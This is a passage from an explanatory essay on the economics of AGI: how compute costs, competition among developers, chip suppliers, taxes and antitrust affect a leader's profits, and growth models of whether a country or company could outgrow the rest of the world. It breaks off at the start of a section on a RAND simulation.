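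How the economy reaches that point also affects the leader. If AGI arrives when computing power is scarce, firms automate each kind of work only once they have computing power to spare for it, and the value of a unit of computing power starts high and gradually falls. If computing power is already plentiful, firms automate each job as soon as software can do it, and wages in that job may drop suddenly. Restrepo's figures suggest that scarcity is possible. He puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second, based on an estimate for early 2023, and the human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, so the world's computers could match only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. Capacity has grown since then, and an AI may need more or less computing power than a brain does. But if the figures are even roughly right, the first AGI could be far too scarce to replace most workers, and its owner would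 reserve it for the most valuable work.

Restrepo takes the growth of computing power as given, so his model can't be used to predict whether chips would keep earning more than they cost to make. In *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI*, Byrnes (2025) argues that two familiar economic principles lead to opposite answers. The first is that when the number of workers rises, people find new productive things for them to do, so labour stays valuable. By this principle, the price of AGI should stay high. The second is that when demand for a product rises, manufacturers build more factories and learn to make it more cheaply. AGI is also a manufactured product, made of chips, software, electricity and robots, so its price should fall to its cost of production.

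Byrnes uses socks to explain the difference. If demand for socks quadruples, their price rises until new factories open, then returns to about where it was. AI workers, unlike socks, can found companies and think of new work for other AI workers, so demand keeps rising as supply does. The price at any moment depends on which is rising faster. If both principles hold, factories keep making more AI workers and each one remains worth making, so the world economy grows far more than 100% a year. That contradicts a third principle, that economies never sustain such growth. Byrnes calls this a trilemma because nobody can consistently believe all three, and he would give up the third.

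One commenter asked what the price of AI labour should be compared with to judge whether it is high or low. An AI worker could keep earning $100,000 a year as a shrinking share of a growing economy, in which case the first two principles need not conflict. For a developer, the important comparison is with the price of hardware, because the developer's growth depends on (w − m)/K.

The gap between the two prices could be very large. Byrnes guesses that superhuman AGI would cost well under $0.10 an hour to run, or less than $200 for a 2,000-hour working year, against $100,000 for the person in the example. 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* starts from the 20 watts that the human brain uses. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, one cent pays for five hours at that power, and Shulman considers a world in which this much electricity does professional work that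 now costs hundreds of dollars. But these estimates assume that engineers have matched the brain's efficiency, and the first AGI may be far less efficient.

Even then, a developer might not keep the whole difference. If AI labour still sold for $100,000 a year, developers would compete for chips. In the earlier example, they could pay up to $380,000 for one AI worker's hardware before losing money. Chip makers would collect much of the difference until they could expand production.

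If the price of AI labour falls instead, a weaker rival can stop growing, but the leader also grows more slowly and takes longer to extend its lead. A leader that pays $50,000 for hardware per AI worker stops growing when the price of a year of AI labour falls to $17,500. A follower that pays $60,000 stops growing at $20,000. At that price the leader still grows, but by only 5% a year, so it takes about 14 years to double its lead. When AI labour sold for $100,000 a year, the same difference in hardware costs doubled the lead in 2.2 years.

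### When costly AGI still pays

The cap on earnings applies only if the buyer could hire people to do the same work. A buyer who needs the work done quickly may not have that option, because ten chemists can't always finish in one month what one chemist could finish in ten. Suppose a drug company expects a new drug to earn $1 million a day. Finishing six months sooner is worth about $180 million. The company could hire 100 AI workers for six months at ten times a chemist's $100,000 annual salary, and the $50 million bill would still be far less than the gain. However, expensive AI may also be slow. Ord notes that AI which reaches human level by using much more computing power on each task may be slower than people.

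AGI might also do some things that no human worker can. A buyer who wants a proof that no mathematician has found has no wage to compare it with, and will pay whatever the proof is worth. Developers can concentrate their spending on such work. Ord gives the example of using 1,000 times as much computing power on a hard mathematical problem as on a simpler one. If an AI worker earned $1 million a year from such work, even the fleet in the last row of the table, whose hardware costs $1 million per worker, would double in about 11 months. How many AI workers could earn this much depends on how much of this work there is. Ten thousand of them would bring in $10 billion a year, about half of OpenAI's annualised revenue in 2025.

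A state or company might pay extra for AI workers to keep its work secret. To hire 10,000 engineers, it would have to recruit openly and trust all of them, and any of them could leave for a rival, as Samuel Slater did with his knowledge of English spinning machines. AI workers running in the owner's data centre don't change employers, although someone could still steal the model. Secrecy may be worth a lot to a weapons programme or a company with a valuable invention, but they would face the same funding problem as Kokotajlo's secret project.

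AGI can work on reducing its own cost, and this is the reply that matters most for a lasting lead. If a developer spends $10 billion a year on running AI, cutting that cost by 20% would save $2 billion a year, so it could afford AI researchers that cost three times as much as human ones. But it would hire the cheaper humans instead unless the AI were faster or better than the people available, or there were too few people to hire.

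Ord describes one way to use an AI to reduce the cost of AI. The developer lets an expensive model work on problems for a long time, then trains a new model to produce answers of similar quality more directly, and so with less computing power. The developer can then repeat the process, running the new model for longer on harder problems. Ord says OpenAI may have used many runs of o1 to train its successor, o3, in something like this way. If the method continued to work, AGI might be expensive only for a short time.

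Even a short period of high costs could eliminate the leader's head start. Suppose the hardware for one AI worker costs $1 million at first and its price halves every year, reaching the $380,000 break-even price after about 17 months. If costs fall for everyone at once, a follower that was six months behind has AGI well before then, and both fleets begin to grow at the same time. But if each developer has to lower its own costs, and the follower can't copy the leader's methods, the leader breaks even six months earlier. With equal starting fleets, and with wages still at $100,000 and costs halving every year, the leader's fleet would be only about 2% larger when the follower broke even. Two and a half years later, it would be about twice as large.

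## Whether the first developer could keep the profits

A developer can charge close to a human wage for AI labour only while its customers have no other AI to hire. Suppose an accountant costs $100,000 a year, and an AI worker that does the same job costs its developer $17,500 a year, including hardware depreciation. If only one company has AGI, it can charge just under $100,000 and keep about $82,500 a year for each AI worker.

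Now a second company develops AGI at the same cost. It can win every customer by charging $90,000, and the first company can win them back by charging $80,000. Each company gains by undercutting the other until the price reaches $17,500, where neither makes a profit and customers save $82,500 on each job. Economists call this Bertrand competition. It requires that the two products are equally good, that customers can switch freely, and that each company has enough chips to serve everyone.

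If the follower's AI workers cost $20,000 each, the leader can charge just under that and keep about $2,500 per worker. The table compares the three cases for a leader that pays $50,000 for each AI worker's hardware and reinvests all its profit.

| Who sells AI labour | Yearly price | Leader's profit per AI worker | Customer's saving | Growth of leader's fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader alone | Just under $100,000 | About $82,500 | Almost nothing | 165% |
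| Leader, and a follower with costs of $20,000 | Just under $20,000 | About $2,500 | About $80,000 | 5% |
| Two developers with equal costs | $17,500 | Nothing | $82,500 | 0% |

In the middle case, the follower limits the price the leader can charge, even though the follower wins no customers. *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (2026) reaches a similar result for a platform that sends each query to the cheapest AI provider of sufficient quality. The winner's margin approaches the difference between its own cost and that of the next cheapest qualified provider. These margins ranged from 10% to 71%, depending on the task and the quality required.

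The leader's pricing power therefore varies from job to job. A follower whose AI can do accounting but not drug research limits the leader's price only in accounting. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied business use of language models on Microsoft's cloud service and OpenRouter, a marketplace for hundreds of models. Programmers mostly chose models close to the best available, but customers chose much weaker ones for translation and role-play. If that pattern continued, a leader could charge monopoly prices only for the hardest work.

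Even a developer with no competitors can't count on charging as much for an AI worker as employers used to pay a person. Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, model a country that imports AI from a foreign monopolist. The workers it displaces move into other jobs, which lowers wages there. If a displaced accountant would then return to accounting for $60,000, an employer won't pay more than that for an AI worker. The monopolist typically charges as much as this limit allows, so displacing workers lowers its price.

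### How many developers the market can support

A developer that charges only its running cost has nothing left to pay for training, which costs the same however many customers a model has. Suppose developers together earn $30 billion a year above their running costs, and each must spend $10 billion a year on training to keep its model competitive. The market can then support three developers. If the cost of training rises to $30 billion a year and earnings stay the same, the market can support only one.

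Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, see rising spending on computing power as a growing force towards monopoly. They cite an estimate that this spending roughly tripled each year for the leading AI systems. But the market is growing too, and they don't know whether spending or the market will grow faster. They compare AI with the digital platforms of the early 2000s, which competed fiercely and lost money for years before a few survivors began to earn monopoly profits.

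At first, the AI market became more competitive. When Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, 16 developers had surpassed the original GPT-4, and users preferred the top-ranked developer's model to the fourth-ranked one's in only about 58% of comparisons. Elon Musk's company xAI had reached third place within 17 months of its founding. Many observers thought that prices barely covered running costs. But some smaller developers dropped out. Microsoft hired most of the staff of one, Inflection AI, in exchange for a $650 million licensing deal.

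Scarce chips can keep prices up even when there are several sellers. If two developers each have enough chips to run a million AI workers, and customers would hire five million at $60,000 each, neither developer gains by charging less, because both can already sell all their capacity at that price. Scarcity protects the leader's profit only until suppliers make more chips.

Learning from use could favour the largest seller, because more customers provide more data, which improves the AI and attracts more customers. In the model of *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026), the industry tends towards monopoly once the AI's improvement from use is large enough relative to how quickly the data goes out of date. The paper argues that newer training methods push the industry past that threshold. Korinek and Vipra are more doubtful. They say that user data isn't the main source of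 improvement, and cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that a follower can benefit more than the leader if each extra batch of data adds much less than the one before.

They worry more about a feedback loop that the old platforms didn't have. If AI speeds up AI research, the first developer's lead could compound into a large monopoly, as long as further progress doesn't get harder too quickly.

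Customers' habits also protect sellers. Demirer and colleagues found that on OpenRouter, open models, which anyone can download and run, cost about 90% less than closed models with similar test scores but handled less than 30% of the text. Nagle and Yue (2025) found that closed models kept about 80% of use even though they cost six times as much on average. Customers evidently pay for something that the tests don't measure, perhaps reliability or a good fit with their software. But OpenRouter handles less than 1% of the market, and some closed models may cost more to run, so their higher prices may not mean higher profits.

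This loyalty hasn't kept any one developer in front. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share on OpenRouter at some point in 2025, and the most popular model usually lost the top spot within a few months. According to figures collected in *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026), OpenAI's share of business spending on language models fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 40%. Only 11% of business teams changed provider in a year, so much of the shift may have come from new spending and from firms that added a supplier. But a second supplier is often only a fallback. Demirer and colleagues found that most firms using several models did more than 90% of their work with one.

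AGI could make it easier for a firm to switch AI providers by moving its data and rewriting its software. But an AI worker that has spent years learning the firm's business could be as hard to replace as an experienced employee.

Open models are the greater danger to a leader's profits. Once a developer publishes a model, any company with enough chips can sell the model's labour, and the price falls towards the cost of running it. The number of companies hosting models on OpenRouter rose from 27 to 90 during 2025, and more than 20 of them offered some of the same models. Publishing can suit a company that earns its money elsewhere. Korinek and Vipra explain that Meta could give away its Llama models because it made its money from advertising. A follower that can't beat the leader might publish its AGI for the same reason, or a government might pay it to.

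### Selling access or keeping the AI

If rivals drive down the price of AI labour, a developer might stop selling it and run its own businesses instead. A monopolist has little need to do so. In Athey and Scott Morton's model, the monopolist can charge both a fee for each use and a fixed fee for access. If AI would raise a drug company's profits by $300 million a year, the developer could collect most of that through the fixed fee without owning a laboratory.

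A developer with close rivals gains little from keeping its AI for its own use either. Suppose the leader opens an accounting firm staffed by AI workers that cost it $17,500 each. Other accounting firms can hire the follower's AI workers for $20,000 each, so the leader's advantage is still only $2,500 per worker. In-house use is most profitable when the leader's AI can do something no other AI can, and when selling access would help rivals catch up.

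Selling access helps rivals, because they can buy thousands of answers from the leader's model and train their own models to imitate them, a method known as distillation. A developer that uses its AI only in-house avoids this, but competitors can still learn from its products. They can buy a robot or a chip and take it apart, and a drug patent discloses the molecule. The developer may also wait longer for revenue, since a new drug needs years of trials before it earns anything, whereas customers pay for AI labour as they use it.

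The developer would also need things that AGI doesn't supply. To develop and sell drugs, it would need laboratories, trial patients, regulators' approval and doctors willing to prescribe them. To make and sell robots, it would need land, a factory, a power connection and buyers. Forethought puts the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion, so a company that spent $1 trillion a year would need 400 years to buy it all at today's prices. It could buy a few important factories much sooner, but existing owners would still have most of the physical capital that AI labour needs.

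Running its own businesses also ties a developer to its own AI. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) models a merger between an AI developer and a company that uses its AI. The merged firm no longer charges itself a licence fee, so it puts more effort into adapting the AI to the work. But if it commits to that AI, it can't switch when a newcomer offers one that is easier to adapt. The commitment harms a leader only if it falls behind, because its other businesses then fall behind too.

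### The German factories

Since the developer lacks factories, it may have to share the gains with factory owners. In Forethought's example, workers in Germany follow instructions from American AI to make robots and other new technology with their existing machines. Suppose a factory earns $50 million a year without AI and would earn $150 million with it, before paying for the AI, which costs $10 million to run. If only one American developer offers the AI, it can charge almost $100 million, leaving the German owner little better off. If several developers compete, the price falls towards $10 million and the owner earns about $140 million.

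A developer with a monopoly might take even more. Once other factories use AI and cut their prices, a factory without it might earn only $20 million. Its owner would then pay up to $130 million for AI, more than the $100 million it originally added. But if this is the only factory that can make some essential part, the developer needs the factory as much as the owner needs AI, and they would have to bargain.

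In either case, the robots are built in Germany, where they can make more robots. For this reason, Forethought expects most manufacturing after AGI to happen outside the United States, even if American AI is far ahead. It leaves open whether American companies could use their profits to buy the factories, or instruct their AI not to help the owners copy the new technology. If America banned the sale of AI labour abroad, these customers could buy from Chinese developers instead.

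### How concentration could go much further

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) describes a scenario he considers unlikely but catastrophic, in which a few developers come to control much of the world economy. The scenario depends on AGI continuing to require huge investment and secret knowledge. It begins when governments that want economic growth and fear losing to China exempt AI companies from rules on land, energy and data. They also finance and guard the strongest companies, and restrict competition to keep control of the technology.

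With government support, these companies can raise money cheaply and buy energy suppliers, chip makers and businesses that use AI. Other firms want to join this protected sector because its rules are lighter. Carvalho calls the result an "AI black hole". Firms that stay outside face what economists call hold-up, in which a seller raises its price after the customer has become dependent. If an employer has dismissed its accountants and would have to spend $40,000 to recruit and train a new one, it will pay up to $140,000 for another year of an AI worker, even though that is more than an accountant's old wage.

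Hold-up works only if customers can't switch to another developer with equally good AI. Carvalho thinks the leading developers could easily agree to raise prices together if the government had limited their number and exempted them from antitrust law. Customers who expected this could sign long contracts or keep a second supplier, as many firms already do on a small scale. His argument is therefore strongest where the government has removed the competition.

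Carvalho finished the essay days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open reasoning model that came close to the best American ones. He accepts that if AGI proved cheap to build and run, developers would lose much of their power. The profits might then go to companies that build products on top of AI, and the first developer of AGI might not be one of them. The internet's profits similarly went to Google and Amazon rather than to the companies that supplied its equipment.

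### Who else could claim the profits

Even a developer with no rivals may depend on a monopoly supplier. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate from early 2024 that Nvidia sold 98% of the graphics chips used in data centres. If AI labour still sold for $100,000 a year, a sole chip maker could charge close to $380,000 for each AI worker's hardware and leave the developer almost no profit. Google limits this risk by designing some of its own chips. Competition between developers doesn't remove the risk. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) points out that apparently different models may rely on the same chip maker or cloud provider. Electricity suppliers and local planners can also slow a developer's expansion by delaying a power connection or a building permit.

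Investors have a claim on whatever remains. Microsoft had put close to $14 billion into OpenAI by late 2024, and the terms of its first $1 billion investment reportedly allowed it to receive up to a hundred times that sum. Payments to investors leave the developer with less money to spend on chips. But investors can also help a leader stay ahead. In its October 2024 funding round, OpenAI insisted that investors agree not to invest in its rivals.

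A tax on profits slows the loop. At 40%, it would cut the growth of the sole seller's fleet from 165% to 99% a year, so it would double in about eight months instead of five. If the follower pays the same tax, both slow down, but a follower in a country without the tax would gain on the leader. Carvalho expects governments to rely more on taxing companies as AI replaces workers who pay income tax. The developer's home country is best placed to tax it, since an AI company can use tax havens to reduce the profits it reports in other countries. But a government that depends on one company for its revenue may find it hard to oppose that company.

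Antitrust law could block a developer's purchases or break it up, but it is slow. The American government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020 and won a ruling in August 2024. A fleet that doubled every five months would grow more than 500-fold in that time. Regulators reviewing mergers also look mainly at concentration within an industry. A developer that bought one hospital chain, one shipping line and one farming company would not increase concentration in any of those industries, so Carvalho wants regulators to measure how much of the whole economy one owner controls.

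Korinek and Vipra suggest regulating AI more like electricity, by requiring developers to serve similar customers on similar terms. They also consider making developers share research results and give outsiders quick access to their best tools, which would prevent a leader from keeping its AI to itself. They warn that wider sharing could create safety risks. Athey and Scott Morton find that a monopolist whose usage fee is capped recovers the money through its access fee, and vice versa, so price controls would have to cover every kind of charge.

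A government could also take control of the developer. Carvalho notes that states took over factories during major wars, and that Henry Ford's plants switched from cars to bombers in the Second World War. He expects AI to matter to national security in peacetime too, because it could help design new weapons. State control would end the company's independence but might strengthen the country's lead. In the German example, American developers lose most of the gains because they compete with each other. If their government took them over, or set a minimum price for AI labour sold abroad, they could charge monopoly prices, unless the German factories could get equally good AI from China or run an open model themselves.

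## Growth models of one country or one company outgrowing the rest

A country that kept most of the profits from AGI could invest them at home and grow faster than its rivals. Tom Davidson explores this possibility in a Forethought essay on outgrowing the world, which he calls speculative. In his extreme case, the country ends up producing more than 99% of world output.

### Why a larger economy might grow faster

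Today a country can build more machines but not more workers, so doubling its machines less than doubles its output. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, uses two formulas to describe how AGI would change this. In the industrial age, output is Y = A F(K, L), where A is technology, K is capital and L is labour. After AGI, it is Y = A F(K, L + M), where M is the computing power and robots that can do the same work as people. An economy can make both K and M, so it can roughly double its output by doubling both.

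Suppose a fully automated economy has machines worth $1,000 billion, produces $100 billion a year and spends $30 billion of that on new machines. It grows by 3% a year without any new workers or ideas. If better technology then doubles what each machine produces, the same share of output buys twice as many machines, and growth rises to 6%. A larger economy can also pay for more research, so its technology improves faster.

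Davidson represents this with a formula in which a country's growth rate is proportional to its output:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is initial output, t is the number of years and k is a constant. Suppose the leader starts with an output of 60, the follower starts with 40, and k is 0.0005. The leader grows at 3% a year at first and the follower at 2%. After 30 years the leader produces 60/(1 − 0.9) = 600 and the follower 40/(1 − 0.6) = 100, so the leader's share of their combined output has risen from 60% to 86%.

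The follower in this example is always 16 years and eight months behind the leader. It takes that long to reach an output of 60, then repeats the leader's growth. The lead in years stays the same, like the three-second gap between Kokotajlo's two cars, but more and more growth happens in that time. Davidson gives the example of a leader 14 years ahead when output doubles every two years. That leader is seven doublings ahead and produces 128 times as much as the follower.

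### More than half of the world

The formula assumes that each country grows entirely from its own resources. In practice countries trade, so Davidson thinks the trading bloc is the unit that matters. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If it tried to outgrow the rest alone, the countries producing the other 75% could trade with each other and outgrow it. It also could not easily bargain for terms that would raise its share above half, because a country with a quarter of the world economy loses most from a refusal to trade. A country with more than half could credibly threaten to stop trading, and in principle accept only deals that preserved its lead.

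Davidson thinks AGI itself could raise the leader's share of world output above half. Britain's share rose from about 1% to 8% between 1500 and 1900. If American output likewise grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, its ratio to the rest of the world's would rise from 1:3 to 8:3, and the United States would produce about 70% of the total. China starts from 1:4, so the same increase would give it two-thirds.

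Britain's rise only weakly supports this. It took 400 years and required Britain to grow only about half a percentage point a year faster than the rest of the world. Even at Britain's height, other countries produced more than 90% of the world's output, and Davidson puts Britain's share today at about 3%. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a White House paper, also compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, when industrialising nations began to grow much faster than the rest. But no single one of those nations came to produce most of the world's output.

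The leader's exact share matters a lot. The table applies Davidson's formula to a leader that initially grows at 3%, doesn't trade with the rest of the world and loses no technology to it.

| Leader's starting share | How far ahead it is | Time until it produces 90% of output | Time its output then takes to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50.5% | 8 months | 33 years | 2 weeks |
| 60% | 16 years 8 months | 31 years | 1 year |
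| 72% | 52 years | 27 years | 3 years |

The first row roughly matches the United States and its allies. Davidson's figures for America, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia add up to 50.5%, or less than half without Australia. Such a bloc could outgrow the rest, but it would reach 90% only if its economy could double every couple of weeks, which Davidson thinks may be possible at the limits of technology. Until shortly before it reaches 90%, a leader that starts with 72% needs to grow no faster than some countries already have.

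### Breaking off trade

A leader with more than half of world output would still depend on imports such as chip-making machines. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade would cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level. The leader would keep its majority of world output and could rebuild. Recovery would take about 37 years at 3% growth, but 19 months if output doubled every year. Davidson thinks the leader would more likely reduce its trade gradually, or threaten to end it to get a better deal.

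This reply assumes that both sides lose equally. If the leader falls from 60 to 20 while the others fall from 40 to 20, its advantage is gone. The side that makes the goods hardest to replace would lose least, and that may not be the leader in AGI. A quick recovery also requires very fast growth at the time of the break, but in Davidson's own formula, an economy that has shrunk to a third of its size grows at a third of its previous rate.

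### Copying the leader

Davidson finds copying the most convincing objection. If American companies sold AI labour to foreign firms like the German factories, each buyer would learn how the technology worked, which would help other firms in its country. The US government could in theory charge for that extra benefit, but it would have to supervise a huge number of private sales.

Even a small gain from copying can greatly increase the follower's output. In the example with starting outputs of 60 and 40, suppose copying adds two percentage points a year to the follower's growth. After 30 years the follower produces about 410, compared with 100 without copying. The leader produces 600, so its share is slightly below its initial 60%. If copying adds three points, the follower catches up after about 18 years. Japan and China each gained on the United States faster than that for long periods in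 the twentieth century.

Kokotajlo answers that copying, like leaks, would still happen at human speed. Foreign engineers would need months or years to take a new product apart and learn to make it, and by then it would be obsolete. In the example, the follower's gain from copying therefore stays at two points while the leader's growth keeps accelerating. In year 33, only three years after the shares looked stable, the leader produces 6,000 and the follower about 1,190.

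His answer works best if the follower has only human engineers. A follower with AI slightly worse than the leader's could also copy faster, and one that could buy the leader's AI might use it to copy. So the outcome depends on how good the follower's AI is while the leader is growing fastest.

Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. A democracy might refuse, because the effort would shut out friendly countries and make its own citizens poorer for a time. Davidson thinks the effort would most likely come from the United States and its allies, if they extended their controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. Alternatively, a small group could seize power in the leading country, use obedient AI to run the government, and stop sales that helped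 foreigners.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is more confident in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness. He thinks growth could reach tens of percent a year and that the leaders' economies would far surpass the others within a decade. If the leader grew by 30% a year and the rest by 3%, its economy would grow about tenfold relative to theirs in ten years. But he warns that China could steal the AI unless American companies greatly improve their security. After such a theft, the follower would grow very fast too.

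The country that leads in AGI may not have the fastest-growing industry. Davidson and MacAskill's *When will AI transform the physical world?* discusses whether authoritarian regimes could lose the race to AGI but still win the race for industrial dominance. A follower might do this if it obtained good enough AI and could build factories and power stations much faster than the leader.

A successful bloc could also split later. Davidson doubts that this risk would deter a bloc united by an ideology such as democracy. Members might also use AI to make promises they could not break, or they might accept the risk, as people who stage coups do. A single country would face less risk, because its government could prevent part of the economy from breaking away.

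### Taking unclaimed resources

A leader could also try to increase its share by taking resources that nobody owns, such as those of the high seas or space. About a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. Davidson suggests that a country able to collect all of the Sun's energy could increase output a billionfold, provided it had enough raw materials. That is 30 doublings, which would take about 700 years at 3% growth and 30 years if output doubled annually. The argument therefore also depends on growth far above today's rate.

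Expanding into space might not increase the leader's share. A country with 60% of world output might take only 60% of the solar system's resources, especially if the others saw what was happening and joined in. It would take more if the first arrivals could keep latecomers out, and Davidson leaves open whether they could.

Even without increasing its share of world output, a country could make a temporary lead permanent by using it to acquire resources. Suppose a country produces 90% of world output because its technology is better. Once it reaches the limits of what technology can do, other countries catch up and its share falls. But if it has already taken 90% of the solar system's resources, its rivals will have only 10% of the energy and materials even after they copy its technology.

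Davidson says outgrowing the world is possible without breaking any international norm. That is hard to reconcile with taking most of the solar system, because the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to appropriate any part of space. He also leaves military responses out of the analysis. Rivals that expected to fall permanently behind would have a reason to act early, and a country with nuclear weapons can deter one with a much larger economy.

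### One company against the world

In an appendix, Davidson considers whether a company could do the same. It would first need a monopoly on frontier AI, the most capable AI of its time. The first company to automate AI research might briefly improve its software much faster than its rivals. It could then use its superior products to attract investment and buy most of the world's AI chips. It might also lobby for favourable regulation or sabotage its rivals with cyberattacks. Once AI did far more thinking than people could, the company would control nearly all of the world's cognitive labour.

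A company with AGI would still need physical capital to produce most of the world's output. The world's physical capital is worth $400 trillion, about four times its annual output. The company could buy only a small part of it before a rival caught up, and would have to use that part to build more. In one generous calculation, the company starts with $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months before it loses its monopoly. If its capital doubles every month, it ends up with $512 trillion, more than the rest of the world has.

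The result depends almost entirely on the doubling time. The table keeps the rest of the world's capital at $400 trillion.

| Doubling time | Company's capital after nine months | Time until it passes $400 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $512 trillion | 9 months |
| 3 months | $8 trillion | 2 years 2 months |
| 1 year | $1.7 trillion | 8 years 8 months |

The starting amount matters much less. Starting with $100 billion instead of $1 trillion, a company that doubled its capital every month would need 12 months instead of nine.

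In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson tentatively estimates that physical capital would double about once a year immediately after AGI, given current physical technology but abundant AI labour to design and manage production. The number of robots in the world last took six years to double. Even before robots took over physical work, AI could direct human workers. The article's guess is that more productive workers, better-run organisations and more people in manual jobs could together increase physical output about tenfold.

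Damon Binder, a researcher with a background in physics, reached a similar figure with a different method, using input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. The tables indicate how much steel, electricity and machinery an economy needs to make more of each. In an interview with Fin Moorhouse for Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Binder finds that if labour were free, the economy could double roughly every year, even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* presents his case in more detail and defends the assumption of very cheap labour, arguing that even if the first AGI cost as much as human workers, it would cost a fraction as much within a year.

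Monthly doubling is a much stronger assumption. On Davidson's figures, each dollar of physical capital now yields about 25 cents of output a year. Even if people consumed nothing and no machines wore out, the capital stock would take almost three years to double. To double every month, each dollar would have to yield more than $8 of new capital a year, about 33 times as much as now.

Davidson said he would bet against such fast doubling immediately after AGI. He thought it plausible but unlikely that a company could outgrow the world, since it would also have to keep its monopoly and prevent the government from intervening. In a note added later, he said he should have considered the AI that would exist just after a software intelligence explosion, which would be far more capable than the first AGI and might design machines that reproduced much faster. This made the company's success seem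 more plausible to him. How much faster machines could reproduce depends on whether better designs can shorten the slow physical steps, such as construction and testing.

### Why most economists expect slower growth

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, argue that tasks which still need people would limit growth. They call these tasks weak links, because an economy needs all its tasks and can't make up for a shortage of one with a surplus of another. For example, unlimited software would not help a nurse care for a patient with dementia overnight.

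They calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. Output would be multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where s is the share of national income that those tasks account for now, and σ measures how easily the economy can substitute one task for another. Suppose machines take over all cognitive work, about a third of income. With the authors' preferred value for σ, 0.3, output rises by less than a fifth. If σ is 0.5, it rises by half, and if σ is 0.75, it more than triples. If σ is 1, there is no limit.

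Jones and Tonetti also simulate growth. In their model, automation leads to new ideas, which make further automation possible, so growth accelerates as in Davidson's argument. But if machines continue to improve at the rate typical of American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. Average income in 2060 is 13% higher than without any acceleration. If one country had this AI and another stayed on the old trend, the leader would gain only that much on the follower in about 35 years.

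If all machines improve as fast as computers have, growth in the model approaches 10% in 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In newer runs of the model, which Jones presented in May in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), growth in this case reaches 13% in 2040. A reply, Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), predicts at least 30% by then, because its author expects automation to happen sooner. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) identifies weak links as the main reason the two groups' forecasts differ so much.

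The historical part of this evidence is uncertain because nobody has a record of which tasks machines took over in each decade. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool to estimate this. They call the approach a "heroic measurement" and mark their numbers as preliminary.

In their model, as in Davidson's, growth explodes once machines can do everything and the last weak links disappear. AGI, as defined here, could do essentially all valuable work, so the disagreement is mainly about how long it would take to reach that point. Jones says growth won't speed up much until the vast majority of weak links are gone. An AI that did only cognitive work would leave many of them in place.

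Other economists doubt that growth would accelerate much even with very capable AI and robots. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists between October 2025 and February 2026 for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). The median economist expected American output to grow by 2.5% a year. Economists gave a 14% chance to a scenario for 2030 in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can work in any home or factory. If that happened, the median economist expected growth of 3.5% a year, which would make the economy about 25% larger in 2050 than it would be with 2.5% growth.

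In the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, some economists explained their forecasts by pointing out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity after people began to use them widely. Others said that power stations, data centres and robot factories take years to build, or that no developed economy has sustained growth above 10%. Their forecasts were uncertain, with an 80% range of 1% to 7% for growth in 2050 in the fast scenario.

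Robot manufacturing illustrates the problem of slow investment. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* finds that production doubles about every three years on average, and that output can't grow much faster until new factories open. The supply of high-precision gears would limit humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year, which is around 30 times current production but tiny compared with the billions of people who work. Epoch AI expects suppliers to raise this limit in the coming years. AGI could help them design better gears and factories, but someone would still have to build the first factories and gears from those designs.

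### What growth models can establish

A growth model can show which assumptions would let a leader outgrow the world, but not how likely those assumptions are to be true. A forum user who recommended Moorhouse's interview thought that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely one is. Survey forecasts give probabilities, but no economist has observed an economy with AGI. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed more about the economic effects of highly capable AI than about how soon it would arrive.

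Small differences in the assumptions can determine whether one economy outgrows another. Jones and Tonetti summarise the strength of the feedback in their model with a number, Φ. If Φ is above 1, growth keeps accelerating, and the larger of two isolated economies pulls away, as in Davidson's formula. If Φ is below 1, growth eventually settles at Φn/(1 − Φ), where n is population growth, so two isolated countries with the same Φ and n end up growing at the same rate.

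Jones and Tonetti estimate Φ at 0.95 for American business as a whole. With population growth of 1% a year, this gives an eventual growth rate of 19%. The rate would be 9% if Φ were 0.90 and 99% if it were 0.99. Their estimate for the computer industry is 2.06, far above the threshold. In their simulation of American business, an economy that eventually automates everything and one that never automates the last 3% of tasks grow almost identically for the next 75 years, so growth data would not soon show which path the economy is on.

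## A simulation of a leader and a follower

Sytsma's report for RAND, published in February 2026, models both a leader and a follower, whereas Jones and Tonetti model a single economy. It also includes copying, which Davidson's growth formula leaves out. In the model, copying narrows the gap between the leader and the follower, while several kinds of feedback widen it. Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, varying the strength of these forces.

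### The three gaps

The model tracks three gaps between the leader and the follower:

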